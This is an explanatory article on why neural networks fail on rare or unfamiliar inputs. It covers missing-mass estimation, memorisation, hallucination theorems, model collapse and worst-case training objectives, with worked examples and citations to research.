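# Rare, severe and fast failures in trained neural networks, and how training data and heavy use affect them

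## What tail risk, brittleness and speed of failure mean

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer, through many layers of simple arithmetic. Networks recognise objects for self-driving cars, read medical scans, and write text and software. Most work well on most inputs, but a few of their failures are so rare that ordinary testing misses them and so harmful that they outweigh thousands of correct answers. Researchers study how these failures arise, how quickly they happen, how much damage they do, and how much the training data and the amount of use affect each of these.

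### What training controls and what it leaves alone

Engineers train a network to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post with examples rather than hand-written rules. They pair each example with its correct answer and run an algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The algorithm searches for parameters that make a score called the loss small. In a vision system, the loss covers errors such as missed objects, wrong object types and wrong positions, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). For a text model, the correct answer is usually the next word in a sentence that someone has already written.

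With n examples xᵢ, correct answers yᵢ and parameters θ, the score is an average:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here f is the network and ℓ is the size of its error on one example. Now split the examples into a common kind and a rare kind, where the rare kind makes up a share ε of the total:

L = (1 − ε) · L_common + ε · L_rare

Suppose that ε, the share of examples that are rare, is one in 10,000. If the network goes from getting every rare example right to getting every one wrong, its average error rises by only 0.01 percentage points. If its error on the common examples falls by 0.02 points at the same time, the average still improves. When ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a network with an average error of 1% can fail on every member of a group that makes up 1% or less of the examples.

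The National Academies describe the same trade-off, in which statistical learning reaches a low overall error partly by doing worse on rare cases in order to do better on common ones. A large enough network can avoid this trade-off on its training examples by fitting all of them, including the rare ones. But the National Academies point out that even zero loss on those examples guarantees nothing about new images, because the theorems that bound the loss on new data rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice. And if a kind of input is missing from the training examples, it adds nothing to the summed loss, so training does not directly push the network to get it right.

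One remedy, known as cost-sensitive learning, is to change the score so that dangerous errors count for more. The National Academies recommend it for scenarios where a mistake would do the most harm. It helps only if somebody has anticipated the scenario and collected examples of it.

### Failure probability, severity and tail risk

Suppose two networks are each used a million times. The first makes 10,000 mistakes that cost a dollar each, and the second makes one mistake that costs 10,000 dollars. Both average one cent of harm per use. In a test on 1,000 inputs, the first network will make about ten mistakes, while the second has a 99.9% chance of making none and looking like the better product.

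The comparison makes the average look more useful than it often is in training, because the average here measures harm and the training loss often does not. If the loss only counts wrong labels, mistaking a pedestrian for an unknown object counts the same as mistaking one breed of dog for another.

The networks differ in failure probability and severity. The failure probability, p, is the chance that one use of the model produces a specified failure. It is one in a hundred for the first network and one in a million for the second. This probability is undefined until someone specifies what counts as a failure. Severity is the size of the harm when a failure occurs, which is $1 for the first network and $10,000 for the second. It depends heavily on what the network controls. In 2018 an autonomous Uber car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona at night. According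 to the National Academies, its perception system had wavered between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking. The same wavering would do no harm in a program that sorts holiday photographs.

Safety engineers combine the two quantities into risk. The National Academies define safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, so the term covers both reactor meltdowns and car crashes. The simplest such function multiplies probability by harm, but the result is again an average, and it is one cent for both networks. Tail risk is the part of the risk that comes from very unlikely but very harmful outcomes, and measuring it requires looking at the far end of the distribution. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions two measures from finance. Value at risk is the loss that outcomes exceed only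 with some small chosen probability, and conditional value at risk is the average loss in the cases beyond that point. Over the worst one in a million uses, the average loss is one dollar for the first network and 10,000 dollars for the second.

### Brittleness and off-distribution inputs

The training distribution is the range of inputs that the training examples came from, including how often each kind of input occurs. An input is off-distribution if inputs of its kind are absent from that range or very rare in it. A network is brittle if it works well within some range of inputs but much worse outside it.

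Brittleness is a lack of robustness. The National Academies use "robustness" to mean good performance under conditions somewhat different from the expected ones, and "reliability" to mean good performance under expected conditions. For example, a drone-racing network trained by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but the National Academies report that human champions easily beat the same network after a small change to the track. *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, 2025) divides the causes of failure into a lack of reliability and a lack of robustness.

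Brittleness and tail risk overlap but are different. A brittle network can be harmless if its inputs stay within the familiar range, and a network can make disastrous errors within that range on inputs too rare to have much effect on its average error. The failure probability p also depends on the inputs as well as the network. A model trained on scans from a university hospital may do badly on a few unusual patients there. If the same model is installed at a hospital where such patients are common, p is higher.

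### Three meanings of "speed of failure"

People use "speed of failure" for largely unrelated things. One is steepness, or how much performance falls for a given departure from the training data. A network degrades gently if its accuracy falls by two points in light fog and four in heavy fog, and steeply if it falls by forty points in slight haze. Andrew Lohn's paper on brittleness calls for testing performance outside the training distribution. Measuring steepness requires a measure of distance from the training data, and the obvious ones work badly. The National Academies observe that, because images have so many pixels, a pixel-by-pixel comparison puts every picture far from every other.

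Speed can also mean how soon a failure occurs during use. The standard measure is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment or step, given no failure so far. If the hazard stays constant at p per use, the average wait is 1/p uses, which is a million for the second network above. If the hazard rises, because a task runs long or because conditions become less like the training data, an estimate based on early uses will be too optimistic.

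Speed of failure is how quickly harm spreads once something has gone wrong. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses the Flash Crash of 2010 as its example. Automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, then to one another's reactions, and wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. The example concerns automated systems in general, but neural networks can be part of similar loops. Networks can also fail together without any loop, when one unusual condition reaches many copies of the same system at once. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that put traffic signals out of action. A number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on, apparently more than the company's remote operators could handle, and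 Waymo suspended its service for the day.

### Data and use

Four quantities could plausibly change how often, how soon and how badly a network fails.

Dataset size is the number of training examples. Engineers often plot accuracy against dataset size to get a learning curve. According to the National Academies, these curves can be regular enough to estimate how much data a target accuracy will need. The target is normally an average.

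Data accuracy is the share of training examples whose labels or content are correct. In object recognition, a person draws a box around each object in an image and names it. Some boxes are missing or misplaced, and some names are wrong.

Completeness is the share of situations arising in use that the training data cover. A larger dataset is not necessarily more complete. Adding a million photographs of upright stop signs, for example, does not cover the case of a sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Completeness is the hardest of the four to measure, partly because of the trouble with distance and partly because many projects reuse data collected for another purpose. The National Academies treat the training data as the specification of a learned component, the counterpart of the written requirements for ordinary software, and conclude that this specification will always have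 gaps because nobody can collect every combination of inputs.

Frequency of use is how often people or other programs run the model. Heavier use can lead to more failures without changing p. At a million uses a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day.

### Who has called for research, and where they disagree

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues, then at UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, made an early call for work on rare, extreme events. They argued that even simple concepts have long tails. A stop sign may be tilted, half hidden or made of lights, and a driver should ignore one printed on a shirt or mounted on an open gate. Models trained on internet data and on petabytes of driving data still failed on unusual road scenes at the time, so the researchers argued that existing massive datasets were not enough. They asked for benchmarks that change conditions drastically, including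 in ways that people can't handle; simulated worlds with random shocks and feedback loops; deliberately strange sources of data; and models that adapt after release. They thought matching human performance would not be enough, because the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 had shown how badly groups of people handle extreme events. The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, later asked more narrowly for methods of estimating a network's tail risk.

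The National Academies' committee compared machine learning accuracy with engineering safety standards. Commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, so a person flying every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident. Safety-critical systems commonly have to keep their error rate to one in a billion. The committee gave the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, as 97.0%, a figure from a 2019 paper. That is an error rate of 3%, more than seven orders of magnitude higher. The two error rates are not strictly comparable, since most ImageNet errors would hurt nobody and safety standards count dangerous failures, often per hour of operation. But the gap is large enough to remain after considerable adjustment for these differences.

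The National Academies committee listed ten research gaps. One is the lack of public datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each, which would let researchers train for low risk across a range of scenario frequencies instead of one fixed mix. Others concern tools for specifying data, checks on whether a network relies on accidental correlations, and accurate estimates of uncertainty. The committee also raised questions that nobody can yet answer in general, such as how to bound the shift in conditions a system will meet, or how to estimate how many kinds of object are missing from its training data.

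The committee considered only physical harm and left chatbots aside. Ziosi and colleagues cover general-purpose AI, including its misuse, in a paper hosted by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They note that risk analysis needs both a likelihood and a severity, but historical data on low-probability, high-severity risks are sparse or absent. Analysts can ask experts for estimates, but the limits of that technique for advanced AI have not been studied enough. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately propose no solutions and instead ask developers, researchers and specialists in fields such as biosecurity to work out how to make risk models comprehensive with so little historical data, how to combine evidence from tests, usage records and incident reports, and how to present the results without false precision.

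Carchidi, writing for the New Lines Institute, a US foreign-policy think tank, proposes that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years into neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic systems (programs that follow explicit, human-written rules). Carchidi also calls for new metrics to evaluate these hybrids, a study of whether autonomous systems need formal "readiness levels", and a research institute with $80 million to $100 million in funding.

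The sharpest disagreement is over how to use neural networks in safety-critical systems. The National Academies call the gap between the networks' performance and safety-critical standards "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone", and Carchidi quotes the passage with approval. The National Academies committee wants better components, but in the meantime it would build a dependable system around an undependable network, with radar and lidar to catch what the camera misses. To reach an overall failure rate of one in a billion with a network that errs on 3% of images, the other safeguards could miss only about one in 30 million of those errors, and a strange enough object may defeat several safeguards together. Carchidi regards the plan as a nonstarter because an error-prone part endangers the whole system, and if engineers isolate that part until its errors no longer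 matter, they also lose most of the benefit of having it.

Carchidi's evidence for hybrids includes a test of planning with stacked blocks. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard problems but only 23.63% of those needing 20 steps or more, while Fast Downward, a symbolic planner, solved every one. o1-preview dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to current models. Carchidi's stronger argument is that the planner, unlike the network, comes with a guarantee. But the planner works from a formal description of the blocks and the permitted moves, and nobody has such a description of a road. If a network has to supply it from camera images, the system is again exposed to the network's errors. The National Academies also doubt neuro-symbolic models, which they say do best in simulated environments and generalise poorly to new tasks. Carchidi concedes that the programme may fail and defends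 it as a hedge that would take little money from other research.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. The National Academies list safety cases among the standard tools. But Ziosi and colleagues doubt that a method designed for mature technology suits general-purpose AI, because a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has identified, and may create false confidence about unpredictable, severe failures.

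The calls also differ on what additional data can do. Hendrycks et al. and the National Academies want data that is more unusual, better specified and sorted by scenario. Carchidi wants researchers who avoid "excessive reliance on data-driven techniques", and sees no sign that current research on language models is heading towards the reliability that safety-critical work needs.

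## How rare cases are missed when training data are small or incomplete

A network learns to handle a kind of input from examples of it, or from other examples similar enough that what it learns from them still applies. Training data contain few examples of rare kinds, and any finite dataset will miss some kinds entirely. How much this matters depends on how many kinds are rare or missing and how often they come up in use.

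### Frequency and how well a case is learned

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of frequency by asking 38 language models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32 works. An automated service looked up each reference, and the score combined the reference's accuracy and relevance. In 37 of the 38 models, scores rose with the number of works on the topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known parameter count, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout.

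Larger models did better on both common and rare topics. In the curve that Smith and colleagues fitted to 16 of the models, ten times as many parameters helped about as much as 1,600 times as many works on the topic. But they estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rural topic, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has. The study is correlational, and the number of published works is only a proxy for how often a topic occurs in the training data, which nobody outside the companies can inspect.

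How well a model learns a rare case depends on more than the number of examples. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compared models trained on 10 million and 100 million words, and found that models learned words with the same number of occurrences better from the larger corpus. A rare word is presumably easier to learn when the model has already learned the words around it.

### Estimating what the data lack

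The missing mass is the total probability of the kinds of input that never occurred in the training data. It sounds impossible to estimate, since it concerns things nobody has seen. But Alan Turing and I. J. Good, working at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, found a simple way. Count the kinds that occur exactly once in the data, known as singletons, and divide by the number of examples:

missing mass ≈ n₁ / N

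To see why this works, suppose we remove one example from the dataset at random. The remaining N − 1 examples include none of its kind only if it was a singleton, which has probability n₁/N. The removed example is also a random draw independent of the other N − 1. So n₁/N is, on average, the probability that a new input is of a kind missing from a dataset of N − 1 examples.

If a dataset of 1,000,000 examples contains 50,000 singletons, the missing mass is about 50,000/1,000,000, or 5%, so about one new input in 20 will be of a kind that the dataset doesn't contain. The singletons are in the data, and their number is only a measure of how much probability is spread over kinds about that rare.

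The estimate needs independent examples drawn from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Frames from a driving video are not independent. An overturned lorry that the car passes once will appear in dozens of consecutive frames, so it won't count as a singleton, and the estimate will be too low. If both conditions hold, completeness is one minus the missing mass. The estimate also needs a rule for deciding when two inputs are of the same kind. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) instead treats an input as seen if it lies within a chosen distance of a training example, but for images this again raises the problem of measuring distance.

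A more serious problem for tail risk is that the estimate is least reliable when the missing mass is tiny. The estimate is zero for any dataset with no singletons, yet a kind of input with a probability of one in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a million examples. An estimator is consistent if its proportional error shrinks to zero as data accumulate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the missing mass is consistent for every distribution. Turing and Good's estimate is consistent when the frequencies follow a power law, according to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018).

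### How fast more data fill the gap

Power laws are a natural assumption here, because the frequencies of words, objects and topics roughly follow them. Suppose that the k-th commonest kind has probability

p_k = c · k^(−a)

where a is above 1, so that the probabilities can add up to one over an endless list of kinds. A kind with probability p is absent from N independent examples with a chance of (1 − p)^N. The expected missing mass is therefore

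M(N) = Σ p_k · (1 − p_k)^N

The factor (1 − p_k)^N is close to 0 if p_k is much larger than 1/N, and close to 1 if p_k is much smaller. So, roughly, the data contain every kind with a probability above 1/N and none of the rarer ones. The boundary is at the rank K where c · K^(−a) = 1/N, which gives

K = (cN)^(1/a)

What remains is to add up the probabilities of all the kinds beyond K. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

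M(N) ≈ c/(a − 1) · K^(−(a − 1)), which is proportional to N^(−(1 − 1/a))

For a = 2 the missing mass falls as one over the square root of N, so a hundredfold more data cuts it tenfold. The approximation gets the exponent right but not the constant in front. For values of a closer to 1, progress is much slower:

| a | A missing mass of 5%, after 100 times more data | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
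|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 100 times more |
| 1.5 | 1.1% | 1,000 times more |
| 1.24 | 2.1% | about 150,000 times more |
| 1.1 | 3.3% | 100 billion times more |

Real values of the exponent seem to be near the bottom of the table. Smith and colleagues got 1.23 or 1.24, depending on the method, for a catalogue of 65,026 scholarly concepts. The exponent is close to 1 for words in ordinary text (*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, 2025). If use of a model grows at least as fast as its training data, the number of encounters with unseen kinds rises even as the missing mass falls.

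*Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives the same exponent for the error of a simple learner on power-law data. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), researchers studying how people master debugging, assembly and repair work had reached it independently. The exponent stays the same even if a network needs more than one example of a kind to get it right. If it needs 50, the boundary moves from 1/N to about 50/N, which raises the error by a constant factor.

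The derivation could be too pessimistic for two reasons. First, the number of kinds may be finite, in which case the missing mass eventually falls exponentially. Second, it treats every kind as a separate fact to be learned, but a network that has seen many breeds of dog may well recognise a new one. Missing mass measures the share of inputs on which the network has to generalise, and only some of those inputs will produce failures.

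### Why learning a long tail requires memorising single examples

A singleton, a picture that resembles nothing else in the dataset, could be the first example of a kind that will come up again, or it could be a fluke or a labelling mistake. Classical advice is to keep the model simple enough to ignore such examples. Neural networks instead fit them, often reaching 95–100% accuracy on their training examples. They can exceed 90% accuracy on ImageNet's training images even after researchers assign the labels at random.

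Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a good learner has to fit even examples that are the only one of their kind when the data have a long tail. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of a certain species photographed from below. In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations appear only once. If such a subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, fitting its one example will probably improve accuracy on its other members, and so reduce the overall error by about 1/n. If the subpopulation is far rarer, fitting the example gains almost nothing. One example isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so a learner has to fit both kinds to benefit from the useful ones.

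By Feldman's definition, a learner memorises an example's label if it gets the example right after training on it but would probably get it wrong otherwise:

mem(i) = Pr[correct on example i, trained with i] − Pr[correct on example i, trained without i]

The main theorem puts a price on failing to fit singletons. In its simplest form, where all labels are correct,

error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong)

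where τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it supplied exactly one example. Feldman works this out for 50,000 subpopulations with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, and 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one that the learner fails to fit costs at least 0.47/n. A learner that fits none of them ends up about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible, which has an error of about 15% on a ten-class problem.

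Evidence from privacy research fits the theory. Differentially private training limits the influence of any single example, so it rules out this kind of memorisation. In results that Feldman cites, it lowered accuracy on a dataset of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%, with the same type of model. Methods that simplify or compress a network should similarly lower accuracy, and the theory predicts that most of the loss will be on the less frequent groups.

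The theory assumes that fitting one member of a subpopulation helps with the others. Feldman proves this for some simple classifiers, but only argues that it is likely for deep networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes it as unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare features may also help a model with new cases that combine them.

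Feldman's theory is also about average error. An outlier far rarer than 1/n barely affects that average, but it may matter most if failures on it are severe.

### Facts that appear once, and false answers

Memorising one person's birthday does not help a model predict another's. Such facts are the worst case for a learner because no pattern connects them. Kalai and Vempala studied them in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which proved a first version of a theorem about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to models that respond to questions and may answer "I don't know".

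The proof converts a language model into a classifier. Let E be the set of plausible but wrong answers. The classifier accepts an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. The test set is half valid answers and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's rate of false answers is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus some corrections. If a birthday was absent from the training data, no classifier can pick out the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the model must make errors there too. The share of questions about absent birthdays is a missing mass, which can be estimated from the singletons.

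With at least 99% probability, the result is

err ≥ sr − 2/E_min − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, divided by N, the number of training examples, and E_min is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model gives answers above the probability threshold with how often those answers occur in the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model that has only had next-word training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The 20% estimates how often questions will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw, so it may still be right about the birthdays it saw once.

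The correction terms are not always small. For the earlier dataset, with a million examples and a singleton rate of 5%, the third term alone is about 12%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With a billion examples, that term drops to 0.5%, and the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 4% if δ is zero. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate is about equal to the singleton rate, so no theorem could give a minimum much above that rate for calibrated models in this setting.

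The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions, and that the right answer to each question is random and unrelated to the other answers. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher when the first two assumptions fail. The third restricts the result to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model could not work out.

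Calibration is the most disputed assumption. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary next-word training pushes δ towards zero, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce the loss. Later training may not keep δ low. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had only next-word training. For example, a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. They think false answers persist in finished products largely because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so developers select models that guess.

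Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reply that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid false statements. In the original framework, any model that puts probability on statements outside its training data will almost certainly put some on false ones, calibrated or not, and more data alone cannot prevent this. The lookup program avoids the problem because it never produces a new statement. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough good data can make hallucinations negligibly rare. The two results are compatible, because a rate can be tiny without being zero. But the amount of data needed can be very large, because the missing mass falls slowly when the tail is long.

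Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the main experimental test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained very simple models, which predict each word from only the previous one, on 10,000 statements about films, and varied the share of facts that appeared once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows a hallucination rate below the singleton share because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. The coefficients varied a lot between models, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

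Small Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, were then fine-tuned on invented biographies, and fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations. In one of these models, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40%, with little change in accuracy on direct questions. The repetition makes the model overconfident about a few facts, so it generates those more often and makes fewer doubtful claims. This may be a drawback for anyone who wants the model to cover other subjects. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. All of these models are very small by current standards.

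Rarity doesn't explain every false answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models are notorious for inventing references. Yet books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training data. They suggest that neural networks are simply worse than databases at storing titles. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found many errors that depended on facts the same model stated correctly when asked only about those facts. More training examples of those facts might not help much.

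In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) criticize Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption makes discovery practically impossible, whereas in science some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. If a fraction γ of the plausible candidates a model outputs are true, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each falsehood, or one when γ is a half. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models from two families to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, using datasets with different singleton rates. Higher singleton rates led to more correct proposals on test cases from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. So a developer who removes singletons to suppress hallucinations may also reduce the model's ability to make discoveries.

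### When models train on the output of other models

Generative models produce more and more of the text and images online, and developers collect some of this output in new training sets. Shumailov and co-authors showed in 2024 that if each model trains on the output of the one before, the tails of the original distribution, which contain the rare cases, disappear and the output degenerates. They called this model collapse.

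Rare kinds of case disappear first because of the same sampling arithmetic. If each generation of a model trains on N samples from the previous one and reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, a kind with probability 1/N has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample. If it is absent, the model gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. The chance that it has disappeared rises to 73% by the fifth generation. A kind with probability 10/N is almost certain to appear in the first sample, but has an 18% chance of disappearing within ten generations. For a kind with probability 100/N, the chance over the same period is less than one in ten million.

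Unlike perfect copiers, real networks give some probability to things they never saw, which could slow the loss of rare cases, but they also make systematic errors. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the process as a random walk of the model's parameters and finds that biased estimation speeds up the collapse. If every generation gets the same amount of data, information loss keeps accumulating.

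However, few developers would throw away all their real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding the new synthetic data to it. Replacing the old data led towards collapse, but no collapse appeared when data accumulated, across a range of model sizes and architectures. The paper also proved that, for a simplified model trained on accumulated data, the test error stays below a fixed limit regardless of the number of generations.

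Later work has not settled whether this is enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews the dispute. Some theorists proved that training remains stable if a non-negligible share of the data stays real. Others proved that collapse can persist even when real and synthetic data are mixed, or argued that accumulating data only delays collapse and that each generation may need fresh real data. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) similarly interprets the earlier experiments as showing that quality or diversity declines when too little fresh real data is added.

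Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. A limit on average test error is reassuring about typical inputs, but the average can stay low while a model gets worse on kinds of input that make up one in 100,000. Keeping the original data guarantees that its rare examples stay in the training set, but doesn't help with kinds of input that the original data lacked, and new kinds keep appearing.

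### Giving more weight to the worst cases

If the average loss neglects rare cases, an obvious remedy is to train on something other than the average. Conditional value at risk, the measure borrowed from finance, can serve as a training objective. For the worst fraction q of n examples with losses ℓᵢ, it is

CVaR_q = min over t of [ t + (1/(qn)) · Σ max(ℓᵢ − t, 0) ]

The minimum occurs when t is the loss that only a fraction q of the examples exceed. Examples with losses below t then stop contributing, so the algorithm trains only on the examples with the highest losses.

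Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, needs people to sort the examples into groups beforehand, for instance by weather or by patients' age. It then minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

L_worst = max over groups g of [ (1/n_g) · Σ ℓᵢ over the examples in g ]

where n_g is the number of examples in group g. Take again the rare kind that makes up one in 10,000 training examples, where complete failure adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average error. If the network makes no other errors, the same failure raises the conditional value at risk over the worst 1% by one point. If the rare kind is a group of its own, the group DRO objective rises by 100 points.

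Minimising the loss on the worst group or the worst 1% of examples can fail when a network is large enough to fit all its training data. The loss is then near zero on every training example, including the worst ones, so reweighting them has little effect. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) reports this failure for group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss. The networks fitted their training data perfectly but did badly on new examples from some groups. Group DRO worked when combined with much stronger regularisation, which means penalising large parameters or stopping training early so that the network can't fit every example. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10–40 percentage points on a language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

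This is in some tension with Feldman's theory, in which failing to fit singletons reduces accuracy, but the two deal with different situations. Sagawa and colleagues used groups that were known in advance and had enough members to share a pattern, so the network could learn the pattern instead of the individual examples. It cannot do that when a group has only one member. Conditional value at risk does not require groups, but it gives the most weight to the examples with the highest loss, including mislabelled ones.

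Neither objective can directly improve performance on kinds of cases that are absent from the training data. Both amount to a weighted sum of losses, Σ wᵢ · ℓᵢ, that shifts weight towards the worst training examples, and a missing kind has no term in the sum. In group DRO, n_g would be zero for that kind, so its average loss would be undefined. A model can improve on missing kinds only indirectly, through features they share with kinds in the data.

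A good training score does not rule out such failures. Suppose the missing mass is 5%, meaning that 5% of inputs in use are of kinds absent from the training data. A network could have zero loss on the worst 1% of its training examples and still fail on all of the worst 1% of its inputs in use, because those could all be of unseen kinds.

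## Why networks fail on inputs unlike their training data

A network has to rely on features it learned from other examples when it processes a new kind of input. If its training photographs showed cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, it may tell the animals apart partly by the colour of the ground, and then mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) call the animal's shape an invariant feature, because it is linked to the right answer in every setting, and the background a spurious feature, because its link to the right answer holds only in the training data. Researchers often call a spurious feature that a network relies on a shortcut.

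Networks use the background even when the shape is clear, easy to learn and enough for a perfect score. Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to two properties of the training data, geometric skew and statistical skew.

### Geometric skew

Take a classifier that receives two numbers for each photograph. The shape, s, is positive for cows and negative for camels. The background, b, is 2 for grass and −2 for sand. The classifier computes

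score = w_s · s + w_b · b

and answers "cow" if the score is positive. Training chooses the weights w_s and w_b.

Suppose first that every cow has s = 1 and every camel has s = −1. With enough training, the linear classifier approaches the max-margin solution, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. This solution has the smallest weights that give every cow a score of at least 1 and every camel a score of at most −1. A cow on grass requires w_s + 2w_b ≥ 1, and a cow on sand requires w_s − 2w_b ≥ 1. Any weight on the background makes one of these harder to satisfy, so the solution is w_s = 1 and w_b = 0. The classifier does not use the background, even if 99% of the cows are on grass.

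Real photographs vary in how clear the animal's shape is. Among thousands of cows on grass, some will be hard to make out, while a handful of cows on sand may all be clear. Suppose the least clear cow on grass has s = 1 and the least clear cow on sand has s = 5, with camels as the mirror image. The conditions are now w_s + 2w_b ≥ 1 and 5w_s − 2w_b ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are w_s = w_b = 1/3.

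| Photograph | s | b | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass, in training | 1 | 2 | 1 | Cow |
| Cow on sand, in training | 5 | −2 | 1 | Cow |
| Camel on sand, in training | −1 | −2 | −1 | Camel |
| Camel on grass, in training | −5 | 2 | −1 | Camel |
| New cow on sand, less clear | 1 | −2 | −1/3 | Camel |

The classifier gets every training example right, including the cows on sand, but still fails on new cows on sand whose shapes are no clearer than that of the least clear cow on grass. Training produces this solution because using the background more than doubles the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example.

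Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate only the exceptions (cows on sand and camels on grass) by shape, divided by the size needed to separate the whole dataset by shape. If the background is scaled to be 1 or −1, then, leaving out some correction terms,

1 − 2√r ≤ w_b ≤ 1/r − 1

In the example, r is 0.2 and the rescaled background weight is 0.67, between limits of 0.11 and 4. These limits are loose, but the lower one rises toward 1 as the exceptions become rarer and r approaches 0. Swapping the background then lowers a cow's score by about 2, enough to misclassify a cow that had scored 1. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed on handwritten digits and small photographs that larger datasets need larger weights. They suspect that larger datasets contain more of the rare, difficult examples, but do not prove it.

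### Statistical skew

Even without geometric skew, a classifier may rely on the background when training stops. In the earlier example of animals with equally clear shapes, suppose the background is scaled to 1 or −1 and a fraction p of the photographs have the usual background. If both weights start at zero, the first training step moves the shape weight by one unit and the background weight by p − (1 − p) units, which is 0.8 when p is 0.9. As the classifier improves, its loss shrinks, and so do the later steps that could correct its reliance on the background.

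With an exponential loss, where an example's loss is e to the power of minus its score (with the sign reversed for camels), and with training treated as a continuous process, the weights after time t are

w_s + w_b = ln(1 + 2pt)
w_s − w_b = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

When p is 0.9, the background weight rises to about 1.1 and stays there. After that, the background matters less only because the shape weight keeps growing, which it does logarithmically. The ratio w_b/w_s starts at 0.8, falls to 0.26 at t = 100, and is still 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. At t = 100, a misleading background about four times as strong as those in training is enough to change the answer. Nagarajan and colleagues prove the same logarithmic rate for a wider class of tasks and show that convergence is slower when the spurious correlation is stronger.

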